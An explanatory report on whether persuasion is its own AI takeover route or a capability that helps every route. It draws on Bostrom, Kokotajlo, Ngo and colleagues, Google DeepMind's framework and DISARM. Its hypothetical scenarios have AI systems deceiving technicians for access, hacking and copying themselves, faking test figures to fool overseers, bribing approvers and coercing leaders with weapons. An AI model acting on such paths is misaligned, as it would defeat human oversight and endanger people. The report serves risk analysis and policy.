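# Persuasion in AI takeover scenarios: a separate route or a capability used in every route

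## What a takeover route is and what an enabling capability is

An AI takeover is an event or series of events in which artificial intelligence systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes, and humans cannot readily take it back. No takeover has happened, and experts disagree about whether one could. Researchers who take the possibility seriously often list a few means by which it might happen. These lists commonly include cyberattacks and weapons, and often persuasion, which is changing what people believe or do through communication. Other researchers treat persuasion as a skill, like planning, that an AI system would use whether it went on to use malware or a pathogen, and so don't count it as a separate way of taking over.

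### What counts as a takeover

The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. This excludes cases in which a small group of people uses AI to seize power for itself, or the world becomes too complicated for people to steer. Bales then distinguishes several possible meanings of "disempowerment". Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation means that people lose the power to build a decent life, even the power to get food and shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole no longer has any influence over how civilisation develops.

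In a footnote to the same paper, Bales notes that AI systems might steer civilisation indirectly by shaping people's preferences and beliefs to suit themselves, which is one way of exercising power over people. He does not count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. Such influence also complicates any definition of takeover that contains the words "against human wishes", since people whom an AI system has thoroughly persuaded may no longer wish for anything else. The sensible reading is that these are the wishes people would have had without the influence. Otherwise a completely successful persuasion campaign could never count as a takeover, and the definition would settle the dispute regardless of the evidence.

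Loss of control is a related but broader term than takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international group of experts, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It can be active, when AI systems undermine oversight, or passive, when people rely too heavily on AI for important decisions. The active form is close to takeover. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, research papers and policy reports and found no common one. Some definitions require superintelligence, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine, and they differ on whether lost control can be regained. So two experts who give different odds of "loss of control" may have different events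 in mind.

### Why analysts sort scenarios into types

The phrase "AI takes over" is too vague for anyone to estimate its probability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that arguments for a sudden takeover typically do not spell out the physical pathways that would lead to the catastrophe. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend writing out the causal steps that lead from a source of danger to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe the result would be, as the nuclear power and aviation industries already do. They use a definition from safety engineering in which risk is a scenario together with its likelihood and its consequences, so the scenario has to be specified before the other two can be estimated.

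There are too many possible catastrophes to treat one by one, so analysts sort them into categories that people can estimate and defend against. This scheme is called a scenario taxonomy. Evaluators write tests for each category, and governments and companies make someone responsible for guarding against it. If the taxonomy gives too much weight to one kind of threat, the defences will too. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) give an example from outside AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Twelve of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's fifteen national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, and the list of capabilities that planners derived from them also favoured terrorism at the expense of other threats.

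A taxonomy can sort scenarios by something other than means. Stix and colleagues rate twelve published scenarios on how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to interrupt. A government could use these ratings to judge how much preparation a scenario deserves, but not to decide which routes to watch. Mengesha and colleagues do use threat classes, but their own pilot gives some reason to doubt how much the classes help in choosing a response, because the responses that scenarios called for varied about as much within a class as between classes. This is weak evidence, since the pilot covered only 13 of 65 government capabilities, with at most two ratings for each.

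In *Solving the Right Problem*, Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute have started a systematic review of existing threat models, which are accounts of the causal path from AI to an existential catastrophe. They say the field has no consolidated overview of these models, so researchers and policymakers may be working from different ones without having examined them.

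### Routes, enablers and three tests

A route is a sequence of steps from an AI system's starting position to a takeover, named after the decisive means used. An enabler is a capability that raises the chance of success at one or more steps of several routes. In bank robbery, for example, tunnelling into the vault and defrauding the manager are routes. Driving is an enabler because it helps the robbers get away in either case, but it doesn't define a separate type of robbery. Lying is harder to classify because it is the decisive means in the fraud but only helps with the tunnelling, where the robbers may lie to a neighbour who asks about the noise.

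A takeover route is a kind of scenario and an enabling capability is a kind of ability, so the two are not alternatives. Touzet and colleagues draw a similar distinction, writing that model capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves". A high score on a persuasion test can be an input to a risk model, but it does not by itself describe how harm would occur.

Three tests help to tell which role a capability plays. The sufficiency test is whether the capability alone could achieve a takeover. If it could, there is a strong case for naming a route after it. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, by PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, announces a website that tracks progress in dangerous capabilities and sets out four takeover scenarios. One relies on weapons of mass destruction and another on persuasion and manipulation. Both require situational awareness (a system's grasp of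 what it is and where it is running), long-horizon planning, cyber-offence and self-proliferation, among other things. If "alone" meant "with no other skill", both scenarios would fail the test, and so would every other route. A fairer test is whether a system with ordinary background abilities, such as planning, would also need a second means of seizing power. Cyber-offence makes the persuasion scenario hard to classify, because it could be either a background ability or the means by which the system actually seizes power.

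*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the same point with a ladder. An actor starts with some rungs, and AI supplies others. Any missing rungs are the capabilities and resources the actor still needs to cause the harm, so what the actor has is sufficient only when no rungs are missing.

The necessity test is whether other routes fail without the capability. It is easiest to apply when someone has written a route out as a chain. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) breaks a fast AI catastrophe into six conditions that must all hold, so preventing any one of them stops that chain. If persuasion were indispensable to a step in both the cyber chain and the weapons chain, it would be an enabler of the most important sort. But an enabler, as defined above, only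 has to raise the chance of success, so it can contribute to an outcome that would have come about without it. Writers sometimes move from this weaker claim to the claim that a capability is necessary. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assess eight properties of AI systems, including persuasion. Their summary describes the eight as properties that threat models identify as necessary for loss of control, while their introduction describes them as contributing to it.

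The substitution test is whether something else could do the capability's work. An AI system that needs a password might deceive an employee into revealing it, or it might find a software flaw and not need the employee. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that route, but that we can't draw conclusions about overall risk without examining the alternative routes and the weaknesses that several routes share. Mengesha and colleagues apply the idea to defenders, rating a government's capability as necessary in a given crisis only if it has no substitute.

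Necessity and substitution are related, since a capability with a perfect substitute at every step is not necessary at any of them. They are still separate questions because some substitutes are worse than others. Finding the software flaw may take months longer than persuading someone, or exploiting it may be more likely to set off an alarm. In that case persuasion is not necessary, but the attack would be considerably less likely to succeed without it.

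### Four things that persuasion can mean

None of the tests gives a clear answer for persuasion as a whole, largely because the word covers several activities, and sources also disagree about what it includes. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, separate persuasion from incentives such as bribes, which change a person's situation rather than their beliefs about it. They also set aside sound, unbiased argument and study only communication that misleads or manipulates. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, groups persuasion more broadly in its list of seven techniques by which an AI system might gain power. Its entry on persuading or coercing humans includes payment, promises, ideological appeals, blackmail and physical threats. A category that includes payment and blackmail will look far more dangerous than one limited to misleading talk. Here,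 persuasion covers both honest and dishonest communication, and manipulation is the part of it that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses.

Most people probably think first of AI shifting mass opinion. An AI system could flood public debate, or talk privately with millions of users, until a population supports something it would otherwise have opposed. 80,000 Hours lists this separately from persuading particular people, and groups it with lobbying and weakening institutions under broader social influence. Levy and colleagues also set aside persuasion of the mass public, leaving it to social scientists who understand how influence campaigns spread.

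An AI doesn't need a campaign to win over a few powerful people. In one scenario by Levy and colleagues, the chief executive of an AI company cuts safety testing short because the company's own AI system has given the executive the false impression that a rival is about to overtake the company. A head of government or a general could also be the target.

Recruiting willing helpers differs from both because the helpers may know exactly whom they are working for. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, observes that an AI system could recruit human allies. Some might join for money, which involves little persuasion in the narrow sense. Others might be sincerely convinced, perhaps by arguments that contain no lies, which a defence designed to detect deception would miss.

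Deceiving one person into one act is the smallest of the four in scale. Security specialists call it social engineering, which means manipulating a particular person into doing something that helps an attack, such as approving a change or giving access. AI agents have already attempted it outside the laboratory.

These activities may well get different results on the same tests. Deceiving one engineer fails the sufficiency test because no engineer can hand over control of the world, but such deceptions could be used in nearly any route, and a software flaw can often replace them. Swaying mass opinion might conceivably be enough for a takeover in a country where votes confer power, but it seems to add little to a covert intrusion that is over in a week. For persuading leaders, the result depends largely on how much authority one person can sign away. Helpers do physical work, so they should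 matter less as robots improve. Experts disagree even about attempts to persuade individuals inside AI companies. When Levy and colleagues asked eight experts to rank five such scenarios by risk, almost every scenario received every rank from at least one expert, largely because the experts disagreed about how well persuasion would work in each setting. Eight people is a small sample, but the spread is a reason to distrust any single conclusion about persuasion as a whole.

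### One scenario under three headings

An invented case shows how much the classification depends on who makes it. Suppose a large company runs its computer systems with the help of an AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

1. The system gives a technician a false account of a fault, and the technician grants it wider access.
2. Using that access, it breaks into the networks of other firms and several governments, and leaves copies of itself there.
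3. It recruits people who come to believe in its cause and are willing to do physical work for it.
4. These helpers assemble a weapon that could kill millions.
5. The system shows a handful of national leaders, in private, that it has the weapon, and argues that its terms are the best they will get.
6. The leaders hand over command of their armed forces and infrastructure, and their publics accept the official story that this is a routine modernisation.

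A cybersecurity analyst will probably classify this scenario as a cyber takeover, because the second step turned one company's problem into everyone's. A weapons specialist will reply that intrusions happen all the time without governments surrendering, and that the leaders gave in because millions of people might have died. Someone who studies influence can point out that nobody fired the weapon. Power changed hands because the people who held it agreed to give it up, and at both the beginning and the end, someone believed what the system told them.

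Each of the three analysts can truthfully say that there would have been no takeover without the step they favour. But that is true of every step in a chain where all of them must succeed, so it cannot show which was decisive. The analysts need another rule, and the obvious candidates give different answers. If the decisive step is the hardest one, it is arguably the weapon. If it is the step at which authority passes, it is the leaders' consent, and the takeover is classed under persuasion. If it is the step with the fewest substitutes, it is not the deception of the technician, since a software flaw could have served instead. The leaders' consent is harder to judge by this last rule, because the system might have been able to take by force what they gave up, using the weapon or the networks it already held. In that case, persuasion made the takeover easier, but the takeover was possible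 without it.

A small change to the facts can also change which heading a scenario belongs under. Suppose the fourth step never happened and the weapon was a bluff. The leaders act as they did before and the outcome is the same, but there is no longer a case for the weapons heading. Levy and colleagues class a real threat as an incentive and a bluff as persuasion, though they admit that blackmail is a grey area. Whichever heading the analysts choose, it is still one scenario, not three, and should be counted only once when adding up probabilities.

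There are four positions on how to classify persuasion. On the own-route view, it could be the decisive means of a takeover and deserves a category beside cyberattack and weapons. On the enabler view, it raises the chance of success along many routes, so it should be listed among the capabilities, as it is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and not have its own category. The "both" position lists it twice. TakeOverBench, for example, tracks persuasion as a dangerous capability and also describes a takeover that works through it. Under the "neither" position, persuasion has no heading at all. Mengesha and colleagues, for instance, use four threat classes: power concentration, loss of control, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats.

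## The case for persuasion as a route of its own

The view that persuasion is a separate route starts from the fact that people hold the positions of authority, the weapons and the money. A president can order an invasion, a regulator can approve a merger, and the head of an AI company can decide which safeguards its systems run under. An AI system that directs enough of these people can use everything they control without breaking into anything. It also doesn't have to persuade everyone involved. If a defence minister follows the system's advice, the soldiers obey the minister for the same reasons as before, even if most of them have never heard of the system.

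Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), an AI forecaster, describes a takeover by persuasion alone while discussing his essay *Persuasion Tools* with readers. People would supply the physical force, manage the money and do the research, so it would look as though one group of humans had conquered the rest. He would still call it an AI takeover because those humans would be serving the AI system's goals.

A takeover by persuasion would look very different from one by malware or a pathogen. Ministers would sign decrees and boards would vote, with no systems failing and nobody falling ill, and each decision would be lawful and might even be sensible by itself. The takeover would probably also be slower, since trust takes many conversations to build and important posts change hands only every few years, while malware can spread worldwide in a day. Different people would be in a position to stop it, because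 an incident response team would find no intruder on the network, but a journalist, an auditor or a suspicious colleague might notice that a leader no longer decides anything without consulting the system. It might also be harder to reverse than a hack, because people who have come to rely on an AI adviser may fight to keep it.

The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI system trying to take over through persuasion would need to be only modestly more persuasive than humans, provided it chose its targets well. Its author thinks the heads of AI companies are the obvious targets, and easier to win over than most people, because they got where they are by expecting AI to turn out well and are biased towards things they helped to create. This claim about who is vulnerable is a conjecture based on the author's personal impressions of particular executives, and the whole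 argument depends on how persuasive AI systems turn out to be.

### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

Most takeover scenarios feature an AI system that is general, meaning it can do most kinds of intellectual work, and agentic, meaning it pursues goals through its own actions. In the essay, Kokotajlo asks whether a much more limited system could lead to a similar result. He imagines persuasion tools, which are given a conclusion and an audience and find ways to convince that audience. Some would be news feeds that choose what people read. Others would be chatbots that companies refine over millions of conversations, or "coaches" that tell their user what to say next in a conversation.

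Kokotajlo thinks persuasion tools might become powerful before general AI arrives, for several reasons. Weak versions already exist. Language models make it easy to measure something as subtle as a person's ideology, and developers can train a system towards whatever they can measure. The tools also learn from a whole population at once, while earlier propagandists had to wait for slow and noisy signs of what worked. He thinks even a coach that made its user's requests 30% more likely to succeed would matter a great deal.

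People would then use the tools on themselves. Hardly anyone would choose to be talked into an alien goal, but many would happily use a tool that made them more faithful to the ideology they already hold. Movements would use the tools to make their members more resistant to rivals and to recruit outsiders. Larger movements have more money and data, so their tools would improve faster, and Kokotajlo expects this to produce fewer, stronger ideologies with fewer internal splits. Since every ideology is wrong about something, the world would end up controlled by people dogmatically committed to mistakes, with humans doing all the planning and the AI only persuading.

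Kokotajlo called all this speculation. He thought it unlikely that AI would drive the world insane, expected both the tools and the defences to improve gradually, and gave only a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment. He was more confident that even a small decline in public reasoning would make societies worse at noticing and fixing other AI dangers. If so, the point at which it is too late to prevent a takeover could come earlier.

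The essay's subtitle was *AI takeover without AGI or agency?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). One reader objected that the essay described a risk factor, or a way for some humans to gain power over others. Kokotajlo conceded that the subtitle had been a mistake, but still thought the outcome could be called an atypical AI takeover. Another commenter doubted that the problem was really about AI, arguing that the values that spread most easily tend to win in any period, and that AI is one of many changes that affect which values those are.

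The first reader seems right about the definition. A takeover requires AI systems to gain decisive power, and a tool with no goals doesn't gain power when its users do. Still, the argument gives some support to the view that persuasion is a route of its own. Critics can object to most persuasion scenarios that the AI system would also need to plan, hide and hack. In this scenario it needs none of those skills, because its human users do whatever planning there is. Persuasion therefore comes close to passing the sufficiency test, but the resulting takeover is by believers rather than by AI systems.

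### Assistants, weapons and TakeOverBench

Supporters of the own-route view can cite a scenario in which the AI systems do have goals of their own. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that AI systems trained by current methods may learn to seek power, and it sketches two threats. In "assisted decision-making", AI systems working as personal assistants manipulate their users emotionally, give them biased information and take over increasingly important tasks, including the design of better AI, until they in effect control large corporations and other influential organisations. In "weapons development", AI systems design weapons more powerful than any under human control, gain access to the factories that could make them, and use the weapons to extort or attack people.

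The assistant and weapons sketches look like two routes, one through people and one through technology, and they run at different speeds. Ngo and colleagues link the weapons sketch to older scenarios in which a few AI systems rapidly invent something decisive. They report that many alignment researchers worry more about a gradual loss of control through assistants, with millions or billions of copies at work across society. As early evidence of this danger, they cite the romantic attachment that many users feel towards chatbots such as Replika.

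Ngo and colleagues also give a reason to expect AI systems to become persuasive even if nobody intends it. Developers train many systems on human ratings. When raters hold false beliefs, an answer that agrees with those beliefs scores higher than a true one, so a system may learn the goal of being as convincing as possible. Ordinary training does not reward a system for making pathogens in this way.

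It is less clear that the assistants sketch depends on persuasion. The assistants gain power partly by manipulating people and partly because people delegate to them, and people might delegate even without being manipulated. Ngo and colleagues mention separately that companies and governments could cede control for efficiency and competitiveness. A firm might hand its hiring and purchasing to an AI system because its rivals have done so, without anyone deceiving its directors. The sketch is therefore an example of a persuasion route only if people would have kept the important decisions to themselves had the assistants been honest. The weapons sketch may also involve persuasion, since Ngo and colleagues suggest that the AI systems might get into the factories by "hacking or persuasion techniques".

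TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, separates the two more explicitly. Its scenario *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes a system that combines communication, social engineering and long-term planning. The site presents scenarios like this as possible once AI systems have the capabilities listed, not as predictions of how events would unfold. In another of its scenarios, AI systems that already occupy powerful positions collude with each other. The assistants described by Ngo and colleagues would fit there about as well as under persuasion.

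The separate heading is weak evidence that persuasion is a route of its own. The site's makers wrote the scenarios themselves, and PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory admit that models of existential threats from AI have had little serious academic attention. Of the four sources behind the persuasion scenario, one is about a cyber espionage campaign and another reports Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The other two are a philosophical paper on manipulation and the paper by Ngo and colleagues. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* has only one test of persuasion, MakeMeSay, a game in which a model tries to get its conversation partner to say a particular word. That is far less than persuading someone to hand over a ministry. By April 2026 the MakeMeSay entry was 13 months old, and its best score was 60%, by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

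### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) also gives manipulation its own heading, alongside cyberattack and weapons. The framework sets out how the company checks whether a model has become dangerous and what it does if so. It centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will require extra safeguards. Google DeepMind calls them Critical Capability Levels.

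The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so. A capability therefore gets a threshold only if the company can trace a path from it to severe harm, even if it is generally useful to a wrongdoer. Such paths are close to what this report calls routes. The company identified four domains this way: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and a combined domain for AI research ability and misalignment.

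A model reaches the manipulation threshold when it can, through its interactions with people, "systematically and substantially change" what they believe and how they act in certain high-stakes contexts. This must also reasonably result in additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A one-off success or a small shift in opinion would not count. "Interactions" seems to mean conversations with the model, so it is doubtful whether the threshold covers propaganda that a model writes and people read elsewhere. The company does not list the high-stakes contexts.

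*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold in September and said that it built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. The company still marks the threshold as exploratory, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and warns that the threshold may change substantially. Version 3.1 of the framework added a lower tier of thresholds, meant to catch significant risks before they become severe, but manipulation doesn't have a lower threshold yet.

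For each threshold, Google DeepMind recommends a level of security that developers should use to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft and tampering. The levels follow a scale by the research organisation RAND. Level 2+ adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to RAND's second level, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, earlier versions recommended only the second level for misuse risks.

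| Threshold | Recommended security | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Level 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a leak could do great damage. The groups that would gain most are unlikely to be skilled thieves. |
| Cyberattack | Level 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model, but automated cyber-defence and social adaptation would limit the damage. |
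| Harmful manipulation | Level 2+ | Harm would arrive more slowly, and social defences against large-scale misuse are viable. |
| Acceleration of AI research | Level 3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models and to other dangerous capabilities. |

Google DeepMind recommends the same security level for manipulation as for the other kinds of misuse, but its reasons differ. It thinks that harm from manipulation would come more slowly and that society, rather than a security team, could do much of the defending. The view that persuasion is a route of its own relies partly on these two differences. Google DeepMind concludes only that they count against security measures that would substantially hinder innovation.

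One objection to using the framework as support for a takeover route is that Google DeepMind classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. That definition covers a government that uses the model to swing a foreign referendum, but not a model that does so for its own ends. The review procedures reflect the same distinction. The review of safeguards for misuse thresholds applies only before the company releases a model outside Google, so it would not cover a model that manipulated Google's own managers while in internal use. The company does review high-risk internal uses under the research and misalignment thresholds, but none of those thresholds mentions manipulation.

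The objector can add that the company has a term for enablers and applies it to AI research ability, which it describes as a possible "cross-cutting risk factor" for several pathways to severe harm, including misalignment and misuse. That ability still has its own thresholds, so a separate threshold doesn't by itself prove that a capability is a route.

The best reply is that cyberattack and weapons are also listed under misuse, and both regularly appear on lists of takeover routes. The heading reflects an assumption about who uses the capability, and the path to harm may be much the same whoever that is. Google DeepMind describes its safeguards for deployed models as countering the "misuse or misaligned expression of critical capabilities", which allows for a model that uses such a capability for its own purposes. The company also leaves manipulation out of its examples of cross-cutting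 capabilities that risk assessment must consider, which are agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding.

This reply adequately defends the comparison with cyberattack and weapons. The omission from the list of examples is weaker evidence, since nobody claims that the list is complete. Severe harm also doesn't have to mean takeover, because a rigged election would be severe and most countries would recover from it. The framework is best read as one developer's judgement that manipulation has its own path to serious harm, which leaves open whether that harm would lead to a takeover. Outsiders can't check this judgement very well. The GovAI commentary observes that the company could justify its choice of thresholds better and that it still relies heavily on internal judgement.

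### How security analysts treat influence operations

Security analysts faced a similar classification question before AI developers did, when they had to decide how to deal with state propaganda and online deception. Some described influence operations as attacks with a full sequence of stages. An influence operation is a coordinated effort, often by a foreign power, to change what a group of people believe, decide or do. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, describes several models of these stages, including one for social media platforms and another for a wider range of defenders.

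The most developed is DISARM, which stands for Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management. Work on it began in 2017, and the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework* names the European Union, the United Nations and NATO among the institutions that have used it. Debunk.org, in *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*, explains how it works. Its developers took their inspiration from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods that hackers use. DISARM has four phases:

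- **Plan:** the operators decide what result they want and study their audience.
- **Prepare:** they create accounts, develop stories and content, and build up an appearance of legitimacy.
- **Execute:** they release the content, amplify it, move people to offline action such as rallies, and try to avoid removal.
- **Assess:** they measure what worked, for use in the next operation.

These phases contain 16 tactics, which are the operators' goals at each stage, and 391 techniques for achieving them. Each technique has a code, such as T0085.001 for writing text with AI, so that analysts in different countries can record the same behaviour in the same way.

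Debunk.org describes an operation before Lithuania's 2024 presidential election in which someone posing as a journalist from the news outlet Meduza lured candidates into online interviews. The operators, whom Debunk.org links to Belarus, edited the candidates' words to fit pro-Russian narratives, used AI to translate the interviews, dubbed them into Lithuanian and put them on YouTube. Debunk.org identified at least 11 DISARM tactics and techniques in the operation. The operators deceived individual candidates only to get material for persuading the public, and they didn't need to break into any systems.

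Defending against persuasion also involves different people from defending against hacking. The EEAS (2026), the European Union's diplomatic service, recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, 27% of which involved AI. It has since published a plan for breaking the "kill chain" of such operations, the stages an attacker must complete. Under the plan, national governments and EU institutions impose sanctions on the organisers, police and prosecutors go after illegal financing, platforms and regulators remove accounts, and researchers and civil society expose the operations. An attacked company's network security team has no part in it. The EEAS also calls this manipulation "mostly non-illegal", which distinguishes it from hacking and helps explain why the usual security rules don't catch it.

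DISARM is a better parallel to AI takeover for some kinds of persuasion than for others. An AI system that tried to shift mass opinion would need accounts, content and an audience, and might leave traces that analysts could classify. A system that advised a head of government in private would leave almost no such traces. DISARM's last phase is also an evaluation of the campaign, which is well short of a seizure of power. Debunk.org points out that finding a technique in use doesn't show how many people saw the result or whether it changed their beliefs.

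The sequence also includes methods other than persuasion. DISARM's Drive Online Harms tactic covers harassment, the release of private information and offensive cyber operations to control what people can see. An influence operation can therefore use hacking, just as a hack can involve deceiving an employee.

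## The case for persuasion as a capability used along every route

A hacker who phones a company's help desk, poses as an employee and gets a password reset has carried out a cyberattack. Few people would call it a persuasion attack, even though the hacker would still be outside the network if the help desk had refused. People who see persuasion as a capability used along every route think takeovers work the same way. A route is usually named after its last step, which in many scenarios is malware or a weapon, but the earlier steps often involve persuading people.

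An AI system that planned to release a pathogen, for instance, would first need several things it probably didn't start with. It would need access to computers that its developers don't watch, which an engineer might grant, and money, which could come from investors who believed in a business. It would need a supplier to accept its order for materials and someone willing to do the laboratory work. It would also need a cover story that satisfied anyone who noticed the purchases, and time, which it would have as long as its developers saw no reason to shut it down. A system that planned to attack power grids would need different equipment but much the same access, cover and time.

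People who hold this view still consider persuasion important. If it helps at many steps, an AI system that got better at it would become more dangerous on several routes at once, whereas getting better at designing pathogens mostly helps with one. The view doesn't require persuasion to be indispensable, though some analysts come close to saying it is. Researchers at RAND, for example, include the ability to persuade or deceive people among four requirements for AI to cause human extinction.

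### Bostrom's superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an early version of this view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six skills that would matter most strategically if an AI system far exceeded humans at them, and he calls these skills superpowers.

| Superpower | What an AI system could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Pursue distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
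| Social manipulation | Recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into releasing it, and influence states and organisations |
| Hacking | Take over computers, escape confinement, steal money, and seize infrastructure or military robots |
| Technology research | Build a powerful military force or a surveillance system |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

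Bostrom expects a superintelligent system to have all of the superpowers, and he does not pair each one with its own kind of takeover. He thinks that a system good enough at improving its own intelligence could acquire any superpower it lacked. In the takeover he describes, an AI system confined to an isolated computer might talk its gatekeepers into giving it internet access, or hack its way out. It then needs a way to act in the physical world, and could take control of robots and automated laboratories, persuade people to do the work, or buy what it needs. The scenario ends with an open strike, by which time the system no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

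Social manipulation therefore has a role at two points, the escape and the search for helpers. Bostrom gives an alternative to it at both, so it is useful but not necessary by the substitution test. A system that could both manipulate people and hack would still have a better chance than one that could only hack, because it could attack whichever defence was weaker. A developer with excellent software security but gullible staff might hold out against a system that could only hack, but would lose to one that could also manipulate people.

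### Capabilities that do harm in combination

Later researchers turned lists of this kind into things that developers could test for. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, set out nine dangerous capabilities. Three of them concern influence over people:

- Deception is the skill of constructing believable lies, predicting their effects and keeping track of what to withhold.
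- Persuasion and manipulation covers shaping people's beliefs and getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, including unethical things.
- Political strategy is the planning and social understanding needed to gain influence where many actors are involved.

The other six are cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to escape its developer's systems and keep copies of itself running.

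Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several of these capabilities, and they call for research into which combinations are most dangerous. As a rule of thumb, they say developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or its goals are misaligned. They apply this rule to all of the model's capabilities together, so the importance of a high persuasion score depends on what else the model can do.

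Shevlane and colleagues also include manipulating people in their descriptions of other capabilities, as we would expect on the enabler view. A model might escape by exploiting a software flaw or by "suborning an engineer", and it might assemble a biological weapon with human help. They add that a model may not need every capability itself, because a user can supply some and the model can outsource others to crowdworkers or other AI systems. Outsourcing creates a use for persuasion, since the model has to get someone to take the job. But a crowdworker who does small tasks for a fee needs very little persuading, and a model that was bad at persuasion could hire people who were good at it.

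Shevlane and colleagues describe capabilities, while 80,000 Hours describes seven techniques for gaining power: hacking, gaining money, persuading or coercing people, gaining broader social influence, developing new technology, scaling up the system's own capabilities, and developing the capacity for destruction. It says these "could all interact with one another". For example, an AI system could get money by hacking or by gaining influence over wealthy people. It could use a threat of destruction to gain social influence, or hack military systems to gain the means of destruction. 80,000 Hours also says that an AI system that is good at deceiving people would find the other techniques easier, but it makes a similar point about self-improvement, which a system could use to strengthen any of its other abilities.

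The same article retells a story from *Superintelligence* in which an AI system relies on deception early and a weapon later. Researchers test the new system in an isolated environment and find nothing wrong, so they connect it to the internet. The economy grows and the researchers win acclaim. Then one day everyone in the world dies, perhaps from a biological or chemical weapon the system made in secret. It had behaved well in the tests because it understood that it had to be deployed to achieve its goal.

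Most analysts would class this as a weapons takeover, but the researchers made the crucial mistake when they trusted the tests. It is debatable whether the system *persuaded* them, since it might never have lied to them or argued for its own release. If persuasion includes behaving well in order to be trusted, it plays a part in almost every scenario in which an AI system hides its goals, and the claim that every route uses it is close to true by definition. In this report, persuasion requires communication, which makes the claim more modest. The line between behaving well and communicating is hard to draw for language models because many of their tests consist of answering questions.

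All three lists put persuasion next to hacking, and two also include weapons. This supports the claim that persuasion works in combination with other capabilities, but it doesn't show why hacking and weapons should have routes named after them when persuasion does not. Defenders of the enabler view need a separate argument for that. The most natural one is that malware can shut down a power grid and a pathogen can kill without anyone's agreement, while persuasion achieves nothing until somebody else acts.

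### Manipulation in twelve loss-of-control scenarios

Written scenarios give a rough check on how often persuasion contributes to other kinds of disaster. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of lost control, and kept the 12 whose outcomes were specific enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They sorted these by outcome, explaining that most scenarios had several mechanisms, often cascading ones, which were largely impossible to separate consistently.

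In two of the twelve, an AI system influences people as a step towards another goal. The first, by Shah and colleagues (2022), begins with hacking and targets people only later. The system breaks into other computers to run illicit copies of itself, which steal billions of dollars from financial systems. It then uses the money to bribe people to approve every software change it makes. Anyone who tries to stop this loses their savings and is harassed online. Under Levy and colleagues' narrower definition, the bribes would count as incentives, not persuasion.

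The other scenario, by Barnett and Gillen (2024), involves manipulation at the start and the end. The AI system takes control of the data centre where it is being trained and fakes its performance figures so that its overseers suspect nothing. It finds security flaws, escapes and copies itself to data centres around the world. Finally, it contacts terrorist groups, manipulates them into making biological weapons and helps them do it. The groups then release the weapons simultaneously.

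A third scenario, by Critch and Russell (2023), has manipulation as its outcome. An AI tool that helps people write emails gradually makes many of them anxious and distrustful, and it takes years for everyone to notice. No AI system gains power over anyone, so this isn't a takeover, but it is the only one of the twelve scenarios that Stix and colleagues classify as human manipulation. They estimate its cost at $6.32 billion a year, assuming that anxiety disorders become one percentage point more common among American adults. Their estimate for Barnett and Gillen's scenario, which they classify as an engineered pandemic, is $14.4 trillion. Manipulation contributes to that scenario too, so someone who read only the headings would wrongly conclude that it is a minor danger.

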